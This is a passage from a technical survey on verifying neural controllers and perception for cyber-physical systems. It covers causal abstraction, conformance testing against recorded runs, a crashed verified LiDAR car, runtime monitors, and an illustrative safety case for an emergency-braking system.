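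In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

Causal abstraction is a stricter test, because it also looks at what happens when someone changes the network's internal values. Suppose a task is to decide whether two pairs of symbols are alike in being "same" or "different". An obvious algorithm compares the symbols in each pair and then compares the two results. For inputs of 0 or 1, a small ReLU network can compute

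u = |x₁ − x₂|, v = |x₃ − x₄|, output = |u − v|,

where an output of 0 means yes. The proposed explanation is that u stands for the algorithm's first comparison and v for its second.

To test it, a researcher can run the network on (1, 1, 0, 0), which gives u = 0, v = 0 and the answer yes, and then on (1, 0, 0, 0), where u = 1. Copying that value of u into the first run changes the output to |1 − 0| = 1, or no. The algorithm also gives no when its first pair becomes "different" and its second stays "same". If the network and the algorithm give the same output after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

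In trained networks, a variable like u is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for a reversible map from a layer's values to new coordinates, and they swap values in those coordinates. Most use linear maps, such as rotations.

### What flexible maps can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if any reversible map is allowed. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

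- The possible inputs can be listed, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some values in every layer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that gives the right answers is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of values that arise from actual inputs. This is because a layer's values identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from those values, compute any variable in the algorithm and put the result in the coordinates reserved for it. After a swap, the inverse map can produce values that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The map is then doing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

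The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With flexible maps, they found perfect agreement between a simple algorithm and untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect agreement only once it was fully trained.

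Flexible maps didn't fit everything in practice. Agreement was low when a map was tested on sentences containing names that weren't in its training data. In a version of the pairs task, an algorithm that copies the first symbol stayed at about 50% agreement even with a flexible map, although Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger map would have done better.

### Restrictions that restore content

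Geiger, Harding and Icard reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) by comparing the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which suggested that almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, since the map shows in principle how to control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network, because a good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the pairs task by comparing symbols, the same method should work when the symbols change from faces to arrows.

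This reply is consistent with the experiment with unseen names, where the flexible map failed to carry over. It also means that high agreement on inputs like those used to find the map is no longer enough evidence. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task.

Their definition of implementation depends on which maps are allowed, so a claim of implementation is incomplete unless it specifies the class of maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Some networks don't store it that way. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a signal and its identity in the signal's direction, which no linear map can separate.

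*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that don't magnify their inputs. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an abstraction can be identified if many of the low-level variables play similar roles, as neurons often do. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions, including the assumption that the match between network and algorithm still holds under intervention.

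An explanation of one network may not hold for a second network that stores the same information differently. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider explanations that assign each concept its own block of numbers. They prove that every such explanation still holds if the second network's coding only rearranges values within blocks and moves the numbers to new positions. Any coding that mixes blocks in another way makes at least one explanation fail.

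Suppose two concepts are stored as the bits X₁ and X₂, and a new coding stores Y₁ = X₁ XOR X₂ and Y₂ = X₂ instead. The new coding loses no information, but setting the first concept to 0 now means copying Y₂ into Y₁, so the first concept no longer has its own bit that someone can change independently.

A team that wants to rely on an explanation of its braking network can run an easy control suggested by Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The team can choose a class of maps in advance, then fit one map from that class to the trained network and another to an untrained copy. If both fit equally well, the agreement comes from the flexibility of the maps and is not evidence about what the network has learned.

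## Comparing the model with recorded and physical behaviour

The proof for the braking car depends on limits that somebody chose, such as 1 m/s² for the difference between commanded and actual braking. Recordings from a real car can refute such a limit or make it more credible. The comparison takes five steps:

1. State the assumption under test and the conditions it covers, for example "on wet or dry asphalt, the actual braking differs from the commanded braking by at most 1 m/s²".
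2. Record the real system under those conditions, along with the commands it received and the accuracy of the instruments.
3. Compare the recordings with the model, using a relation chosen in advance. Otherwise it is tempting to let a near miss through.
4. If a recording doesn't fit, revise the model by widening a limit or adding something it left out.
5. Run the proof again on the revised model.

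The last step can undo the original result. If the car brakes at only 6.5 m/s² in one wet stop after a command of 8 m/s², the limit has to rise to at least 1.5 m/s². The two-metre guarantee held only up to about 1.1 m/s², so the proof fails, and the team has to make the car brake earlier or restrict the guarantee to dry roads.

### Trace conformance and reachset conformance

A trace is the record of one run over time, such as the car's speed at every moment of a stop. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, compare two relations between a real system S and a model M that receive the same inputs:

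- Trace conformance holds if every trace that S can produce is also a trace of M.
- Reachset conformance holds if, at every moment, every output that S can have is one that M can have at that moment.

Trace conformance applies the earlier containment rule to whole runs, while reachset conformance applies it to single moments. Trace conformance implies reachset conformance, but not the other way round. In an example from Roehm and colleagues, the real output swings between −0.5 and 0.5, while every trace of the model stays constant at some value between −1 and 1. Reachset conformance holds because the real output is always within the model's range, but trace conformance fails because the model has no trace that swings.

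A proof that the model's output never exceeds 1 therefore carries over to the real system, while a proof that the output never changes does not. In general, reachset conformance transfers safety properties, which say that the output is never in some unsafe set at a given time. Trace conformance transfers every property that has to hold for all traces, including those about order and timing, such as "once the car starts braking, its speed never rises again". *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties, so a team that only cares about collisions needn't ask for more. (The survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares several other relations.)

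Tests can refute either relation but can't establish it, because recordings show only some of what the real system can do. A refutation must also account for measurement error. After one second of braking from 20 m/s, the model allows speeds from 11 to 13 m/s. If the speed sensor can be off by 0.2 m/s, a reading of 13.1 isn't enough to refute the model, since the true speed may be 12.9. A reading of 13.3 is a counterexample, because the true speed must be at least 13.1.

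*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* requires the safety proof to calculate the model's range in the same way as the conformance check, or more loosely. Suppose the check used a loose over-approximation of 10.8 to 13.2 m/s and accepted a true speed of 13.15 m/s. A proof that used a tighter range of 11 to 13 m/s would then leave out a speed that the car actually had.

Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, explains that after a successful check, safety results transfer to all previous observations of the system. Any conclusion about future runs requires further assumptions.

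### Widening a model until it covers the data

When a recording contradicts a model, engineers rarely need to build a new one. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) keeps the existing equations and adds uncertain terms to the starting state, the inputs and the measurements. An optimisation program then sets the sizes of these terms so that the model covers every recording with the smallest possible range of outputs. For example, if the only adjustable size is the limit on braking error, and the largest error in each of five stops was 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 m/s², the program sets the limit to 0.9 m/s². With several adjustable sizes, the program must also determine how much of a deviation to attribute to the brakes and how much to the speed sensor.

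The method works for both relations above and for a stricter one, simulation conformance, which also requires the model to reproduce the system's internal state. For the car, that state could include brake temperature, so testers would have to measure it.

Lützow and colleagues also bound the chance that the revised model will cover a new run. With n recorded runs and d adjustable sizes, this chance is on average at least

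1 − d/(n + 1).

For a simulated pendulum with five adjustable sizes and 500 recorded runs, the calculated chance is at least 95%, with confidence above 99.9999%. The calculation assumes that the recorded runs and the new run are independent draws from the same distribution. If engineers choose test manoeuvres that push the system hard, the guarantee applies to manoeuvres chosen that way, not to ordinary driving.

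In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) apply reachset conformance to a car's brake system on a test bench. They prove that conforming models of the components combine into a conforming model of the whole. With three components and four variants of each, a team can then analyse 12 component variants instead of 64 complete systems. When a supplier changes a part, the team immediately widens the affected limits by a cautious amount, then narrows them after measuring the new part. In *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022) automate the revision of models that combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

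### A verified racing car that crashed

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) is one of the few studies to put verified neural controllers on physical hardware. The controllers steered a one-tenth-scale car that drove at about 2.4 m/s through hallways with a right-angled turn. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to whatever each ray hits. A full scan has 1,081 rays, far too many for the verifier, so most of the controllers used 21. A neural network turned these 21 distances into a steering angle ten times a second.

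Besides the network, the formal model included standard equations for the car's motion and a geometric calculation of the LiDAR readings. In the middle of a hallway 1.5 metres wide, each side wall is 0.75 metres away, so the reading for a ray at 60° to the shortest line to the wall should be 0.75/cos 60° = 1.5 metres. When a ray is nearly parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty about the car's heading becomes a large uncertainty about the reading, which is 4.3 metres at 80° and 4.8 metres at 81°. Analysing the network took only about 10% of the verification time, and analysing the car and the sensor took most of the rest.

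The specification required a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take the turn. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve 21-ray controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. They used two training algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and networks with two layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The verifier proved that seven of the twelve controllers met the specification.

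They then covered most of the reflective surfaces in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one and drove the car through it ten times with each controller, then ten more times with the surfaces uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than the 0.3 metres in the proof.

| Controller | Verification | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
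|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | Proved | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | Proved | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | Out of time | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | Out of time | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | Out of time | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | Out of time | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | Proved | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
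| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | Proved | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | Proved | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | Proved | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | Proved | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | Verifier crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The sensor caused most of the crashes. When a ray strikes a shiny surface at an angle, it can bounce away instead of returning, and the LiDAR then reports open space where there is a wall. The model contained no such readings, because it gave every ray the exact distance to a wall. Ivanov and colleagues made five rays near the corner go missing at random in simulation. The verified DDPG controller that had crashed in all ten uncovered runs was safe in only 24% of these simulated runs, and two verified TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%.

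The proofs were valid for the car they modelled, whose LiDAR always detects the walls, but the real car's LiDAR sometimes missed them. Comparing sensor readings with the model's predictions could have revealed this without a crash. Somebody could have steered the car past the shiny surfaces by hand and looked for rays that read 5 metres where the model predicts 1 metre.

With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe (91%), which suggests that the model was fairly accurate under those conditions. Verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%), so the results don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. The similar rates aren't very surprising, since a verification attempt that runs out of time is not evidence that the controller is unsafe. The proofs ruled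 out every crash, so the six crashes by verified controllers show that at least one assumption was still false. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to LiDAR faults that the covers didn't eliminate.

In the uncovered hallway, the training algorithm was a far better predictor of safety than the proof was. TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. The verification did contain one warning about the DDPG controllers. To keep its bounds tight, the verifier cut the range of starting positions into slices, and the two verified DDPG controllers needed slices of 0.2 centimetres, while 0.5 centimetres was enough for the TD3 ones. Ivanov and colleagues regard the need for finer slices as a sign that a controller may be more sensitive to changes in its inputs.

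### Adding the missing rays to the model

Four years later, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, carried out the next steps of the procedure: they used the recorded scans to revise the sensor model and then proved safety again. (They describe all twelve original controllers as verified, though the original table shows proofs for only seven.)

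The researchers had scans from 115 runs but no record of the car's position during them, so they first estimated its position and heading from the scans. They compared each real scan with the ideal scan predicted from geometry and marked the rays that differed by more than a threshold. They then trained a network to predict, from the car's position, its heading and the ideal scan, which rays would go missing. The revised model sets those rays to the maximum range and leaves the others at their geometric values.

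Predicting only whether each ray goes missing avoids a problem with generating the distances directly. A ray that should read 1 metre reads 5 metres when it goes missing. A network's output can't jump from one value to the other, so a generator would also produce readings of 2, 3 and 4 metres, and the proof would have to cover many readings that never occur.

Waite and colleagues judged the revised model mainly by its effect on steering, because the difference between two scans can be misleading. Suppose the walls are a metre away, a real reflection removes ray 8, and the model removes ray 9 instead. Both rays are wrong by 4 metres, but the controller may steer almost exactly as it would on the real scan. If the model removes no ray, only one reading is wrong, but that reading could be the one that makes the car hit the wall. The same problem arose earlier with generated camera images, where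 pixel accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to a controller's commands.

By this measure the revised model was much closer to the real scans than the geometric one. The steering error was small on average, but for some scans it was 30°, the whole range from full left to full right. The model was trained on all the available runs, so none were left to test it on.

As a second check, they simulated all twelve controllers with the revised model and compared the share of safe runs with the physical results. For eleven controllers the two differed by less than 30 percentage points, which is about as close an agreement as ten physical runs can show. The exception was the second DDPG controller with 128 neurons, which was safe in 88% of simulated runs but only 4 of 10 physical ones. If the true share were 88%, a result that bad would occur about once in 2,500 sets of ten runs, so the revised model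 probably still leaves out something that made this controller crash.

The new proof covers one TD3 controller and an added network meant to restore the missing rays in the controller's input. It establishes that the modelled car gets through the turn without hitting a wall. The verifier needed 8,236 slices of the starting range, which took an average of about three hours each. The revised model predicts a single pattern of missing rays for each position and heading, so the proof doesn't cover runs in which a different ray disappears at the same position and heading. Waite and colleagues left new physical runs to future work, so the study doesn't show whether the added network would have prevented the crashes.

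### What a handful of runs can rule out

Ten safe runs out of ten are weak evidence that a controller is safe. By the formula used earlier for independent samples, a controller that crashes with probability p on each run has a (1 − p)¹⁰ chance of ten safe runs. That chance is 11% for p = 20% and falls to 5% at p ≈ 26%, so ten safe runs rule out only crash rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

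With one crash in ten, the relevant chance is that of at most one crash:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹.

This reaches 5% at p ≈ 39%, so each of the verified TD3 controllers in the uncovered hallway could have a true crash rate above one in three. The results for the first two DDPG controllers are clearer, because a usually safe controller almost never crashes in eight or ten runs out of ten.

Ruling out a crash rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 consecutive safe runs, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. These limits apply only to conditions like those of the test, so a thousand runs in one hallway would provide little evidence about a hallway with glass doors.

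Measuring the quantity that an assumption limits is usually a better use of test time than counting crashes. If a proof assumes that the braking error is at most 1 m/s², ten stops in which the error never exceeded 0.3 m/s² are more reassuring than ten in which it reached 0.95 m/s², although all twenty stops satisfy the assumption.

Simulators make large numbers of runs practical. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) alternate between training a controller in simulation and testing it on random simulated scenarios. They accept the controller once the tests give 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios break a safety limit or fall short of a performance target. The simplest such test requires 459 successful runs in a row. Each time they accept a controller, they enlarge the set of starting states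 and repeat the process.

The final controllers were then tested on a real cart that balances a pole and on a real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. The controllers trained with simulated noise tracked their targets best overall. A simpler controller with a mathematical proof, based on approximate linear equations of motion, failed to fly the quadrotor's course when the fan was on.

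Passing the statistical test didn't guarantee a successful transfer either. Both quadrotor controllers from the first round had also passed it, for a smaller set of starting states, but failed to complete the course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified set is a useful sign of whether a controller is ready for hardware. They ran only controllers with some form of guarantee on the hardware, so the physical tests can't show how much the guarantee contributed. They also list tighter links between statistical verification and real-world guarantees as future work.

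### Measuring the gap between two models

A simulation-gap function describes how far a simple model can be from a more realistic one in each situation. Let f(x, u) be the next state that the simple model predicts from state x and command u, and let f̂(x, u) be the next state in a detailed simulator. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, look for a function γ such that

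|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every state, every command and each component i of the state. A proof can then use the simple model plus or minus γ. In the braking example, the simple model slows the car from 20 to 19.2 m/s in a tenth of a second. If γ is 0.1 m/s, the next speed is between 19.1 and 19.3 m/s, the same range that the limit of 1 m/s² gave earlier. But γ can vary with the situation, so the proof can allow a large error at high speed without allowing it everywhere.

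Sangeerth and Jagtap compare the two models on a fine grid of states and commands, train a network (the gap function) to stay above the differences, and add an allowance for the points in between. The allowance depends on how quickly the differences can change, which they estimate from data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The allowance can also be large. For a small wheeled robot that moves at most 0.3 metres in each direction per step, it is at least 0.17 metres per step. The method still helped in their test, where a controller designed for the simple model alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle and one designed with the gap function reached its target.

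Detailed simulators often include random noise, so the same command can have different results. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested a controller based on an earlier gap function that ignored this noise. It collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. Their new version bounds the gap to the average next state:

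|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u, w)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u),

where w is the random noise and E stands for the average over it. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. By the calculation above, that rules out collision rates above about 0.3% from that starting point.

The theorem guarantees less than the runs suggest. It covers the average path with a confidence of about 96%, and the average path can be safe even when individual runs are not. For example, a car that passes an obstacle 3 metres too far to the left in half its runs and 3 metres too far to the right in the other half has an average error of zero.

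In both papers, "reality" is another simulator, either Gazebo or PyBullet. Each paper argues that its guarantees help in the real world if the simulator closely matches it, and leaves measurements on real systems to future work. A team using a gap function still has to compare the simulator with a physical robot.

### Error limits for a camera's next run

A perception contract requires the network's distance estimate to stay within a stated error. Conformal prediction can derive such a limit from measured errors with very few assumptions about their distribution. Suppose a test crew carries out 99 stops that were not used to train the network and records the largest error in each. If the next stop is like the others, its largest error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds all 99 earlier errors is at most 1%. If the highest of those was 0.8 metres,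 the team can use 0.8 metres as the contract's limit, with a 99% chance that it holds throughout the next stop.

The crew ranks whole stops rather than single images, and the difference matters. The modelled car needed 29 steps to stop, with one image per step. If each image had an independent 1% chance of breaking the contract, about a quarter of stops would include at least one violation.

The 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 stops that the crew might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives a limit that is too low. The crew can be 95% confident only that the chance of the contract holding is at least 97%. In their work on uncertainty sets, Lützow and colleagues consider conformal prediction as an alternative way to scale a model. They note that its coverage varies more between datasets because the limit depends only on the runs set aside for calibration.

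The guarantee also depends on future stops being like the recorded ones. A new controller can break this assumption even if the camera and the roads stay the same, because it may brake at different distances, which changes the images the network receives. Even when the assumption holds, the 99% is an average over conditions. If 5% of stops happen in rain, the contract could hold in every dry stop and fail in one of every five rainy stops. A team that wants a guarantee for rain has to calibrate on rainy stops separately.

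## Monitoring the assumptions and recording them in a safety case

Tests before release show at most that a proof's assumptions held during the tests. The assumptions can fail later, for example when brake pads wear out or roads ice over. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether they still hold, so that the system can switch to safer behaviour when they don't.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) explains that monitoring the required property itself, such as a gap of at least two metres, doesn't work for physical systems because it is already too late when the check fails. A car doing 18 m/s with 1.9 metres left needed to brake earlier. The paper presents a method for deriving an earlier check from the proof.

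### From a proof to a check

ModelPlex starts with a model already proved safe, made up of rules for the controller and equations for the motion. The monitor checks whether the model could have gone from each measured state to the next. If every pair of states passes, the steps form a possible run of the model. The proof covers every run of the model, so the real system has been safe so far, even if an unverified neural network chose the commands.

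Answering that question directly would be too slow on board, because it involves quantities nobody measures. A theorem prover therefore turns it into plain arithmetic beforehand. Take the braking car again. Every 0.1 seconds its controller either coasts or commands 8 m/s², and the actual braking is between 7 and 9 m/s². Let v be one speed reading and v⁺ the next. While the car brakes, the model allows this pair if

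there is a b between 7 and 9 such that v⁺ = v − 0.1b.

Nobody measures b, but a suitable b exists exactly when

0.7 ≤ v − v⁺ ≤ 0.9.

The gap d must also shrink as the model predicts, so d⁺ = d − 0.1v.

A second check compares each command with a control envelope, like the one described earlier, before the command reaches the brakes. At 20 m/s, the envelope allows coasting only if the gap is at least 33.6 metres, which is the 31.6 metres needed for braking plus 2 metres for the extra step. One approach might go like this:

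- At 20 m/s and a gap of 33 metres, the network chooses to coast. The monitor rejects the command and the car brakes instead.
- One step later the gap is 31 metres and the speed 19.2 m/s. The speed has fallen by 0.8 m/s, so the pair passes.
- After another step the gap is 29.1 metres and the speed 18.7 m/s. The speed has fallen by only 0.5 m/s, which means that the brakes are delivering 5 m/s². The car has left the model, and the proof no longer applies.

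The network's mistake did no harm, because the monitor replaced the command before it had any effect. But with weak brakes that slow the car at only 5 m/s², it needs about 35 metres to stop from 18.7 m/s, and it has 29. The monitor raised the alarm at the first opportunity, but the car will still hit the obstacle unless the fallback can steer around it.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each command whether the car would stay safe if its motion departed from the model by a limited amount until the next check. If the braking could be as weak as 5 m/s² for one step of a tenth of a second, the car would have to start braking with 32.1 metres left instead of 31.6. The extra half metre covers that one step, but not an icy road, where braking would stay weak for longer. If the real system can depart from the model by an unlimited amount between checks,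 no monitor can guarantee safety.

Researchers have derived such monitors for models of cruise control, trains and ground robots. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the method to a safety model for self-driving cars. A monitor is also a program, so it has its own implementation gap. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this gap by generating verified machine code for the controller and its monitors.

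### What such a monitor misses

If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.2 m/s, so the monitor has to accept any measured drop between 0.5 and 1.1 m/s. The weak brakes from the example can then pass the check at every step. After ten steps the car has lost 5 m/s, although under the model it would have lost at least 7 m/s.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) handles such slow drift by keeping running bounds on the true value, based on all the readings so far. For the car, this exposes the weak brakes by the third step, because the readings can then show a total drop of at most 1.7 m/s, while the model requires at least 1.9 m/s even with sensor error.

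A constant error is harder to catch. If the camera network always overestimates the gap by 3 metres, it reports 36, 34 and 32 metres when the true values are 33, 31 and 29. The changes between readings fit the model, so the monitor raises no alarm and the car brakes too late. Mitsch and Platzer assume that sensor errors stay within a known limit. The car needs a second measurement, for instance from radar, to detect errors that exceed it.

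A car's motion shows how much friction the road has only when the car brakes, so the car can cruise over ice for an hour and pass every check.

### Monitors for learned perception

Since a motion monitor can miss errors in the camera's estimates, engineers also monitor the perception network. Many of these monitors are out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of such inputs. The first kind falls outside the conditions the system was designed for, such as a Chinese road sign in front of a European car. The second belongs to those conditions but hardly appears in the training data, such as a rare European sign.

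Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the planned approach. The second flags images with unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). The third compares values inside the network with those it produced for correct detections in training. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not been trained on. The first three columns of figures in this table are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

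| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors missed 52% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct answers. They rejected 41% of all images and caught errors on 9.7%. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 8.2%, which is not much less. This comparison is not quite a fair test of the first monitor, which is meant to enforce the operating conditions rather than predict errors. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too much for safety-critical use.

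The detector for unusual images did better on deliberately damaged ones, but largely because it rejected nearly all of them. In heavy artificial fog, it rejected 95% of images, including most of those the network got right, and let through errors on only 1.2%. With a mild frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 27.2% of images, and the detector let through errors on 22.0% of images.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better figures for another perception monitor. In 100 difficult runs, the network failed its safety requirement 31 times, once by missing a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames in glare. The monitor missed two of these 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. With so few runs, the true rates could be worse. By the paper's confidence interval, the false alarm rate could be up to 3.6%, or one in 28 runs, and a false alarm might mean sudden braking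 on a clear motorway. By the same kind of interval, the true share of missed failures could be as high as about one in five.

An image can be unusual without breaking any assumption of the proof, or look familiar when an assumption is broken, so Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, monitor the assumptions themselves. One of their examples is a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. The proof assumes that the vehicle is in a state from which verification succeeded, and that it moves and senses as the equations describe. A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. The simplest way to combine the two estimates is to multiply them, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This is the exact probability that both assumptions hold only if the confidences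 are accurate and the assumptions are independent. If the confidences are accurate but the assumptions are not independent, the probability can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8.

When at least one assumption was false, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues report how often a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, where guessing would score 50%. The product of the monitors' confidences scored 82%, compared with 80% and 66% for the separate monitors. In a second example, with a car climbing a hill, the product scored 78%, but it overstated the chance of success by up to 18 percentage points in part of its range, and tuning it to be more cautious hardly helped. They don't give rates of missed and false alarms, which depend on the confidence at which the alarm goes off.

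Newer work monitors barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that stays below a fixed level along every motion the model allows and is above that level in every unsafe state. Researchers often train a network to be this function, and then have to prove that it meets these conditions everywhere. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead verifies the network during operation, and only over a short stretch ahead.

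*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the chance of any false alarm during a run of fixed maximum length. Limiting the chance of a false alarm at each check would be a much weaker guarantee, because rare false alarms add up over many checks. In simulations of two systems with valid certificates, the alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit even from the worst starting state. The limit covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

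### What a safety case contains

Before relying on a monitor, a team has to decide what the monitor protects and what happens when it raises an alarm. The team records these decisions in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Someone has to approve the safety case before the system enters service and maintain it as long as the system operates.

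Hodge and colleagues work at the University of York, where two of them, Paterson and Habli, also helped write the AMLAS guidance on assuring machine learning. The group's review derives the requirements for each learned component from the hazards of the whole system. Developers keep the verification data separate from the training data, and independent testers check the trained model, using formal methods where possible. A proof therefore enters the safety case as one piece of evidence that a component meets its requirement. After release, the system has to log any violation that would invalidate the case, and an update plan sets out how people will respond.

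Here is how an entry might look for an invented emergency-braking system whose proof uses a perception contract.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops at least 2 metres short of a stationary vehicle in its lane |
| Model | Braking model 3.2: checks every 0.1 seconds, and braking starts when the estimated gap is at most the worst-case stopping distance plus 5 metres |
| Software | Distance network 4.1 with integer weights, controller 2.0 |
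| Covered starting states | Speeds up to 20 m/s, with the obstacle at least 40 metres away when it enters the lane |
| Conditions | Daylight; dry or wet asphalt |
| Not covered | Pedestrians, ice, night, vehicles that cut in closer than 40 metres |

Each assumption then gets its own line:

| Assumption | Evidence | Monitor | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual braking is within 1 m/s² of the command | 299 test stops without a violation | Compares the loss of speed with the command | Apply full braking and take the car out of service afterwards |
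| The estimated gap exceeds the true gap by at most 1 metre | The same 299 stops, measured independently | Compares the camera's estimate with radar | Use the smaller of the two gaps |
| The speed reading is within 0.1 m/s (the controller adds 0.1) | Calibration of the wheel sensors | Compares the four wheels | Use the highest reading |
| The controller acts every 0.1 seconds | Timing analysis of the program | Separate timer | Brake |
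| The obstacle is stationary | None, because this restricts the claim | Radar measures its speed | Hand over to another safety function |
| The road is free of ice and it is daylight | None, for the same reason | Thermometer and light sensor | Tell the driver that the system is off |

The entry supports a weaker claim than the one at the top. The proof covers every permitted run of the model, but by the earlier calculation, 299 stops without a violation rule out only violation rates above 1%, at 95% confidence. For the first two assumptions together, the team can be at least 90% confident that no more than 2% of stops break either one. The team should either state the claim with that limit or collect more evidence.

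The version numbers matter too. If the team retrains the network, the braking proof still holds, because it depends only on the contract. But the crew drove the 299 stops with the old network, so the second assumption no longer has evidence behind it. Fitting new brake pads would likewise leave the first assumption without evidence.

The last column needs its own evidence because full braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a driver who has just learned that the system is off may not react in time.

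### What aviation authorities ask for

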